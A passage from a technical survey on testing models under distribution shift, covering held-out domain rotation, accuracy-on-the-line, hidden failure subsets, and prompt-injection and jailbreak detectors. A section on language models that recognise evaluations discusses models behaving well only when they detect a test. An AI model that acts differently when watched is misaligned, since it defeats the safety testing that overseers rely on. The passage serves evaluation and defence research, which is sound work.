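By this measure, checking a model takes far fewer domains than training one. Twenty-nine passes are enough to show that at most 10 percent of hospitals fail. In the earlier example, the learning bound from Dwork and colleagues required about 3,300 training hospitals for the same target. That bound is loose, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But part of the difference is real, because testing one finished classifier only requires ruling out that this classifier passed by luck.

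The result also depends on the error threshold for passing. As Dwork and colleagues note, more domains pass when the threshold is more lenient, so a developer can get every hospital to pass by tolerating more errors at each one. The bound limits how many hospitals fail but not how badly, so the classifier could be useless at those that do.

### How real suites break the assumptions

Twenty test sets are not twenty independent draws if they share sources. If they come from only five hospitals, and all the sets from one hospital pass or fail together, $K$ is 5 and the bound is 45 percent instead of 14. Many suites have this problem. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of alteration, such as fog and added noise, to the same test photographs, so it covers no more objects or places than the original photographs.

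The test domains must also come from the settings where people will use the model. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) describes how a developer may test a medical language model without using its users' language or the quantised version they will run, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The study compared answers in English and Hausa with national medical guidance. A frontier model followed the guidance in Hausa, but the kind of model that clinics with few resources can run did not do so reliably. With only 128 responses about three medical conditions, the study is too small to show how common such failures are, but it shows why more English tests of a frontier model would not have found them.

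Sometimes people use a different system from the one that was tested. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a language model that runs on users' own devices. The vendor's published results describe a version with a private add-on trained for the task, while outside developers can deploy only the general base model. The published results may be accurate, but they don't measure how often the base model fails.

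The bound also assumes that the developer can tell whether the classifier passed. Suppose the highest acceptable error is 30 percent and the true error at one hospital is 35 percent. With 50 test films, the classifier would appear to pass about 28 percent of the time. If every failing hospital were like this, 20 apparent passes would support a bound no tighter than 19 percent. With 1,000 films per hospital, a false pass would be very unlikely.

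Choosing among models weakens the bound further. If a developer tests 100 candidates at the same 20 hospitals and keeps one that passes everywhere, that model may have passed by chance. A bound that allows for this is $1 - (0.05/100)^{1/20}$, or about 32 percent. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because many teams compare many models on the same tests.

Finally, the population can change after release. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that once users adapt to a language model, the model helps produce the data it receives. For instance, if people learn to trust its medical answers, they may start asking about more serious symptoms. Tests drawn from their earlier questions would then no longer represent the questions the model receives.

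### Familiar accuracy as a substitute for shifted tests

Independent domains are expensive to collect, so it would help if accuracy on familiar data alone predicted accuracy elsewhere. The main support for this idea is accuracy on the line, which Miller and colleagues studied in 2021 with more than 3,000 models. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

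$R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models tested on later years. Changing the training time, the model's settings or the amount of training data from the same source moved models along the line, but not off it.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, $R^2$ was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so a developer could not have used accuracy on familiar slides alone to identify the models that worked at the new hospital.

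Even a reliable line has to be fitted with some test data from each new shift. A line fitted for ImageNet-V2 does not predict accuracy on sketches. Synthetic shifts are easy to generate but are a poor replacement for natural ones, since Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness to the two. *ODP Bench* (2025) found a similar limit in algorithms that predict accuracy under shift. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

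### When a test can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line reflects flaws in the tests, though researchers have often taken it as a sign that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. They call a test misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts if using the shortcut does not hurt accuracy on that test.

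Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A classifier that relies on the tube does well on treated patients but misses untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

Suppose a classifier can get 75 percent of films right from the lungs alone, and the tube matches the diagnosis in 90 percent of films at the training hospital. At a new hospital, it matches in $q$ percent. A classifier that relies on the tube for a share $s$ of films, chosen at random, and on the lungs for the rest has these accuracies, in percent:

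$$\text{familiar} = 75 + 15s, \qquad \text{shifted} = 75 + (q - 75)\,s$$

If $q$ is 85, relying more on the tube raises both familiar and shifted accuracy. The classifiers fall on a rising line, and the one that looks only at tubes ranks first at both hospitals. If $q$ is 50, relying more on the tube raises familiar accuracy but lowers shifted accuracy, so the line slopes down. The slope changes sign when $q$ is 75. The test therefore exposes the shortcut only if the tube is less reliable than the lungs at the new hospital, and a smaller drop in the tube's reliability isn't enough.

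*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a more general form of this condition. On shifted data, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

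A suite can therefore contain many tests and still reveal almost nothing about shortcuts. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts that change a correlation with the label. A suite with fifty artistic styles covers new kinds of input well but may not test any changed correlations. If accuracy on all fifty tests rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, the tests mostly repeat what in-distribution accuracy already showed.

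However, this argument assumes that classifiers differ only in how much they rely on the tube, as in the X-ray example. Real classifiers also differ in how well they read lungs, and those that read lungs better do better at both hospitals. If they differ enough in this skill, the line can slope upward even where tubes mislead. A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect a test, but it does not prove that the test is free of harmful shortcuts.

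In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), testing in one well-chosen domain revealed a weakness, but reducing it took another such domain in the data. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, colour has the same relation to the label in two domains and the opposite relation in a third. The standard methods were accurate in the first two domains and did badly in the third, so a suite without the third would have made them look robust. Adding a fourth domain where the usual colour link was weaker left a large gap between the worst and the typical accuracy. The gap was much smaller when the added domain reversed the link instead.

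Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for better tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic changes which patients arrive and how hospitals treat them, so it may break correlations that test designers hadn't noticed. Developers can't schedule such events, but they can set aside the resulting data for testing.

### Failures hidden inside an average

A test set that follows the line overall may still contain many examples that do not. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding them. OODSelect records which shifted examples each of hundreds or thousands of trained models classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse.

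Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\,w}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j w_j\Big)^2$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of example $j$, and $\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\,w}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the subset near the chosen size. The table lists the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

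| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita, wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
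| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays have such a subset covering more than half of the test set. The correlation was 0.86 over all the X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* summarizes the result by saying that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another.

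A correlation measures how consistently models rank, not how far apart their scores are. Suppose model A scores 80 percent on three quarters of patients and 60 percent on the rest, while model B scores 78 and 80 percent. Model B is better overall, at 78.5 percent against 75, but slightly worse for most patients. A negative correlation on most of a test set can therefore reflect only small losses for those patients, so a hospital would also need to know the size of the losses.

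The subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled examples. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and it stayed strongly positive on random subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. When the two groups used different network designs, the effect was weaker but still there. Picking the images that CLIP judged least like the training images did not find these subsets, so an evaluation suite built that way could miss them too.

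However, the tests used new models on the same patients. They show that the pattern does not depend on particular models, but they do not show that a developer could recognise the affected patients in advance. In the medical records, a label for other pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, applied to 68 percent of the selected films and 61 percent of all films, a difference too small to identify the affected patients. In the wildlife photographs, the selected animals were more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, which is a more useful guide for collecting data.

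Vision-language models used without fine-tuning did not show the reversal. On the selected subsets, their accuracy on familiar images still correlated with their accuracy on shifted images, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because neither set of images had a special role in training these models. Both sets may have been unfamiliar, or the training data may have included both.

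Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in a preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of aggregation. In the conference version, they changed "often" to "can be", which better fits results that range from 6 to 77 percent of a test set. Many natural shifts follow the line. Teney, Lin and colleagues acknowledge in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies frequently found positive correlations and almost never inverse ones, although inverse ones do occur.

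A developer who cares only about average accuracy, and whose test set has the same mix of patients as deployment, can reasonably choose the model with the best overall score. If a correlation helps across the whole deployment population, a model that uses it has higher average accuracy there. The hidden subsets matter when the mix differs or the developer needs acceptable accuracy for every group.

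*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests this stricter standard directly. It studies provenance shift, a change in how the label is linked to the source of the data, as when a hospital that used to supply most of the pneumonia cases starts supplying few. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but the strength of the shift did, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.97 across the datasets. A developer forecasting worst-group accuracy may therefore learn more from estimating how the link between label and source will change than from running another test on familiar data.

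Shortcut tests can have similar limits for text. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that shifted datasets reveal failures in deployment. It compares results on such datasets with failures researchers had already documented in question-answering models.

### Language models that recognise tests

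In September 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues argued in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the conditions of deployment are part of what an evaluation claims. Their example is self-driving cars, where a crash count means little without the miles driven, and a crash rate from one set of roads may not hold on another. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states the capability, the amount of use, the deployment conditions, how the data were produced, and who had access to them. This is a position paper and does not test the contract, but its central point also applies to language models, where a test of short questions supports claims only about short questions, however many subjects it covers.

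Language models can also sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, every test it detects will miss the same bad behaviour. A developer could run a thousand independent tests of this kind and still have no evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The bound from passed domains would then apply only to tests, not to ordinary use.

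In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked twelve models to classify them. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a pool of 20, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

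They report AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks across nine models, using different transcripts and questions.

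These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so on its own. But a model might also hide what it recognises, which would make the figures too low. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Which model wrote the assistant's side of a real conversation explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference.

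Some models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of responses that mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tasks by altering its internal signals for recognising tests. These experiments are better evidence of a problem than recognition alone, since a model could recognise a test and behave no differently.

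A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rightly cautions. The report measures how often the Beam model mentions being tested, and on most of its safety tests the rate was similar to the rate on real prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on models' internal activity, using 200 test prompts and 200 prompts from real users. In every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7.

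*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that system prompts describing a real deployment did not effectively convince models that they were in real use. Models also reported being tested 13 to 27 percent more often when text was written in the style of an AI researcher. They may therefore recognize a large suite by one research team as a test from its writing style, even if its topics vary widely.

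### Tests built from real conversations

One way to avoid these cues is to use conversations that were never tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and removed identifying information. They then cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the rate of each as a forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

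The method made tests much harder to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Many of the traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions.

The forecasts were also more accurate than those from OpenAI's traditional suite, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the traditional suite. Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the new method's advantage probably comes from sampling ordinary use fairly instead of selecting hard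 cases.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On average, it did about as well as simulation. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. It is therefore mainly useful for warning that rates will change, because that is when a developer most needs a forecast.

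Some forecasts had large errors. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

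Matching the software is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate tool responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this simulator had no extra information, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator had the original session, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing.

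Outside researchers cannot access a company's private traffic, but public conversations can partly replace it. The team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of cases, so the dataset is useful for rough comparisons. The test covered only OpenAI's own models in ordinary chat, and public data may be less informative about other companies' models or about agents.

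Real traffic meets the sampling assumptions better than a handmade suite does, but only for uses that already exist. Past conversations can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked. The main study also left out business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files.

Rare failures remain hard to detect even with this much data. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If no failure appears in that sample, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 30 per 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. Developers still need tests designed to provoke dangers that only a new ability creates, although a model may recognise those tests more easily.

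## How held-out domain rotation works and what it measures

In held-out domain rotation, a developer with X-rays from ten hospitals trains a classifier on nine and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each hospital. This stands in for testing at an eleventh hospital, which the developer can't do. Many published accuracies on unseen domains, including those in DomainBed, come from this method.

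### The procedure

With $K$ domains, the rotation has four steps:

1. Set aside all the data from one domain.
2. Train a model from scratch on the other $K-1$ domains, recomputing anything that depends on the data, such as a vocabulary or a normalisation constant.
3. Measure the model's loss on the domain set aside.
4. Repeat until every domain has had its turn, then combine the $K$ results.

Let $D$ be all the data, $S_k$ the data from domain $k$, and $A(\cdot)$ the model that the training procedure produces from a given dataset. If $L$ is the model's average loss on a test set, the usual combined score is

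$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(A(D \setminus S_k),\, S_k\big)$$

Ordinary cross-validation uses the same formula but splits the films into $K$ parts at random. Each part then contains films from every hospital, so every model is tested only on films from hospitals it has trained on. If a classifier has learned to recognise Mount Sinai's films and call them pneumonia more often, this raises its score.

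### What the score estimates

In *Multiple-source cross-validation*, Geras and Sutton (2013) work out what each procedure estimates when the domains are independent draws from one population. The rotation gives, on average, the error of a model trained on $K-1$ domains and tested on a newly drawn one, whereas ordinary cross-validation gives the error of a model trained on all $K$ domains and tested on one of those same $K$.

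The rotation therefore evaluates a training procedure, not a finished model. Developers usually discard the $K$ models it produces and deploy one trained on all $K$ domains. That model is trained on one more domain than the others, so the rotation tends to slightly underestimate its performance. The difference should be small with ten hospitals but can be large with three. In Zhang and Chen's image experiments, training on two domains instead of three lowered accuracy by about nine points.

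In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) checked these predictions on 103,438 ECG recordings from five collections. They held back one collection to stand in for a new hospital and ran both kinds of cross-validation on the other four. They then trained a model on all four, measured its AUC on the fifth, and compared each prediction with that result. *AUC*, also called AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

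Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC, averaged over diagnoses, by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of model. The rotation's average error was between −0.03 and +0.004, but its errors usually varied more from one collection to the next than cross-validation's did. For one neural network, their standard deviation was 0.14, so a forecast for a single hospital could easily be off by 0.1 even though the errors nearly cancelled out. Counting both bias and spread, the rotation was more accurate in all eight comparisons, though each comparison used only five collections.

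The uncertainty of a rotation score is also hard to estimate. The $K$ results are not independent, because their training sets overlap. With five hospitals, any two training sets share three of their four hospitals. Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator of the score's variance exists, but they propose biased estimators that work much better than those taken from ordinary cross-validation.

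### Pooled, averaged and worst-fold scores

The $K$ results can be combined in several ways, and the choice can decide which training procedure looks best. In this invented example, each entry is the accuracy at a hospital when that hospital was held out.

| Procedure | Hospital A (8,000 films) | Hospital B (1,000 films) | Hospital C (1,000 films) | Pooled | Average | Worst fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
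| 1 | 95% | 65% | 50% | 87.5% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 68% | 80.3% | 81% | 68% |
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 74% | 75.0% | 75% | 74% |

The pooled score weights every film equally, so hospital A dominates it and procedure 1 scores highest. The average weights every hospital equally, and procedure 2 scores highest on it. The average is the natural choice for estimating accuracy at a new hospital, because the size of a dataset is weak evidence of how common its kind of hospital is in deployment. Procedure 3 has the highest accuracy on its worst fold. With only three hospitals, though, that accuracy is probably higher than it would be at the worst hospital in the population, since adding hospitals can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

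Pooling also affects AUC, because it compares scores from different models. Suppose ill patients score 0.9 and healthy ones 0.6 when hospital A is held out, and ill patients score 0.4 and healthy ones 0.1 when hospital B is held out. The AUC is 1 at each hospital. But in the pooled data, B's ill patients score below A's healthy ones, so the AUC drops to 0.75 if all four groups are the same size. A low pooled AUC can mean that the classifier ranks patients badly, or that it ranks them well within each hospital but would need a different threshold at each one.

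### Choosing hyperparameters without the new domain

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of an invariance penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. They compare three rules in DomainBed:

- *Training-domain validation* holds back some examples from every training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain will resemble the training domains.
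- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* runs a rotation within the training domains and picks the settings with the highest average. It assumes that the training domains and the new one come from a common population.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the settings that do best on examples from the test domain. Researchers call this an oracle and use it to see how much better selection might help.

DomainBed's explicit robustness methods hardly beat ERM. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen domains for ERM and two of those methods, of which only MMD aligns feature distributions.

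| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | MMD, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's average ranks eighth of nine methods under training-domain validation and second under test-domain validation. Nearly all of the increase in its average comes from Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, IRM's average rises by half a point and stays below ERM's. When the averages of nine methods lie within two points of one another, a single dataset on which the selection rule matters can change their ranking.

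Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation on many datasets, even though it seems to match deployment most closely. Colored MNIST explains most of the difference in the averages. It has only three domains, so after one becomes the test domain, each validation model trains on a single domain, where the relationship between colour and label doesn't vary. Switching from training-domain to leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's average by 3.2 points with Colored MNIST included and by 0.8 points without it.

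*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested this kind of selection more carefully. Zaveri kept the best 16 of 64 combinations of settings under training-domain validation. He then used held-out domain rotation within the training domains and chose the combination with the highest value of average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains. This rule was developed on two image collections and fixed before it was tested on two others with 14 target domains. It beat plain training-domain validation by 0.10 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to +0.96, and did worse on nine of the 14 targets.

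On all 14 targets, the rule had found settings that scored better in the inner rotation, so the search worked. The inner models may have been a poor guide because they trained on one domain fewer than the final model, or because the training domains differed in ways unrelated to the target. Chance also played a part, since on 11 of the 14 targets the better choice depended on the random seed used in the final training.

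Better checkpoint selection might still help a lot. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares checkpoints chosen on the source domains with those an oracle would choose. With three robustness components combined, source-based selection kept about 53 percent of the oracle's gain over ERM in one set of tests and 26 percent in another. One network was 1.0 points worse than ERM with source-based selection and 2.8 points better with the oracle. These figures probably overstate what a better selection rule could recover, because the oracle picks the checkpoint that scores best on the same data used to evaluate it, and some checkpoints score well by luck.

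The same problem arises when a developer uses one rotation both to choose settings and to report accuracy. Leinonen and colleagues suggest nesting one rotation inside another, using the inner one to choose settings and the outer one to measure accuracy. With ten hospitals and 20 combinations of settings, the inner rotations alone take 1,800 training runs.

### Detecting malicious prompts

Ordinary cross-validation can greatly overestimate performance, even when a benchmark draws on many datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, showed this for classifiers that screen a language model's input for harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions planted in material an agent reads, such as emails).

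The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. For each prompt, a logistic regression computes a score from a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 for the rotation, and repeated the comparison with four language models.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, rotation | Gap in points |
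|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An AUC of 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B means that the classifier ranks 8.8 percent of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4 percent, a 22-fold increase.

The rotation results are pooled AUCs, so some of the loss may come from classifier scores that shift between datasets. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Ranking was also poor within some datasets. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, the AUC was only 0.655.

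Six datasets have official test sets, so accuracy on each can be compared directly with and without that dataset in the training data. Leaving a dataset out lowered its test accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. For Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 82.6 percent. Every Enron email is benign, so every error is a false alarm, and the classifier trained without Enron flagged about one email in six.

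Average accuracy over the 17 datasets was 80.6 percent, but in the worst fold, HarmBench, the classifier caught only 42.8 percent of the harmful requests. Results also depended heavily on the language model. On InjecAgent, where the attacks are instructions planted in the output of software tools, the classifier caught 98.9 percent of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### The dataset as a shortcut

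Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. In these 11, a classifier can predict the label just by recognising the dataset, much as recognising the hospital helped predict pneumonia. It can learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless, which will raise its score in ordinary cross-validation. When Enron is held out, the remaining training data still contain emails, but many of them contain attacks, so the classifier may instead learn to treat the same formatting as a sign of an attack.

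A linear classifier correctly identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Leinonen and colleagues got a similar 96.9 percent for their five collections of heart recordings. The main classifier could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut, but this kind of test doesn't show that it does. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign prompts, the gap between ordinary cross-validation and the rotation was still 12.5 points, so datasets with a single label don't explain the whole gap.

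To look for shortcuts in the classifier itself, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one prompt. These features are easier to interpret than raw activations. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's *coefficient retention* is

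$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, about 1.9 when most datasets are left out, and 0.2 when Enron is left out. Its retention is 0.1, so most of its weight depends on Enron. A negative retention means that the feature's weight changes sign when some dataset is left out.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28 percent) counted as shortcuts at a cut-off of 0.5. On Gemma-3-27B the share was 44 percent. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging on Llama from 14 percent at 0.3 to 56 percent at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have flagged them.

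A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a kind of attack, even a true sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing all 14 features changed the classifier's AUC under the rotation by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

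### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard fixes, the first six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | What it does | Change in accuracy under the rotation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Learns features that make the dataset hard to identify | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
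| Inverse-square-root weights | Do the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The changes are still tiny compared with the accuracy losses of up to 25 points on single datasets.

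The projection result suggests why the fixes failed. Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. A fix that erases everything specific to a dataset will also erase useful evidence if the two overlap.

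This is moderate evidence against explicit robustness training in this setting. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and doesn't rule out a DANN setting that both raises accuracy and gives stable results across random seeds, though none was found. The seven fixes don't include group DRO or an invariance penalty, and all were applied to classifiers that read a fixed language model's activations. Training the language model itself might give different results.

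### A guardrail that lost only two to three points

The same procedure gave a much smaller gap in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's guardrail, PolicyGuard-4B, checks whether a web agent's actions broke a written policy, which might forbid clicking "Delete" without confirmation. The benchmark has about 60,000 pairs of policies and action lists from five simulated websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map.

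Wen and colleagues trained on four websites and tested on the fifth. Accuracy averaged 93.3 percent on the training websites and 90.8 percent on the held-out ones, and the drop on individual websites ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The average drop means over a third more errors, but it is much smaller than the drops on malicious prompts.

One likely reason is that knowing the website does little to predict the label. About 42 percent of the pairs are violations, and Wen and colleagues created some of the other pairs by matching an agent's actions with random policies from the same website. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) supports this explanation. Its standard classifiers had a median AUC of 0.99 in the usual test, but 0.87 when they had to distinguish each attack from the same conversation without the attack. With matched negative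 examples in training, the median stayed at 0.98. This shows that matched negatives remove a shortcut, but because the applications tested were in the training data, it doesn't show that they close the gap on new domains.

The task may also transfer more easily. The guardrail receives the relevant policy with every case, so it has to compare actions with a rule instead of learning what an attack looks like. Models with no training on the benchmark can do this well. Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 89.6 percent on the main test, close to PolicyGuard's accuracy on held-out websites. Much of the skill could therefore come from pretraining and depend little on which websites are in the training set.

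A less encouraging explanation is that the five domains are too similar. The action lists all came from the same agent in the same simulated environment, and the researchers rewrote them using the same small set of verbs. GPT-4o drafted the policies, and another language model labelled most of the pairs. Fomin's datasets, by contrast, came from many separate teams with their own formats.

Wen and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that the guardrail does not rely on artifacts from how they built the data. The gap is a good argument against artifacts specific to one website, but an artifact present on all five would raise accuracy just as much on the held-out one. The labels could be a source of such artifacts. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the benchmark 89.8 percent of the time, about as often as the guardrail did on held-out websites. Some of the guardrail's accuracy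 may come from imitating the labelling model. Testing the guardrail on another team's action logs and policies, with labels by people, would show how much.

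## When held-out domain rotation mispredicts deployment

A rotation score predicts performance at a new hospital well if that hospital differs from the training hospitals about as much, and in the same ways, as each held-out hospital differed from the rest. The prediction can fail in seven common ways. Most make the score too high, but one makes it too low, and another mainly makes it noisy.

### Every fold shares the shortcut

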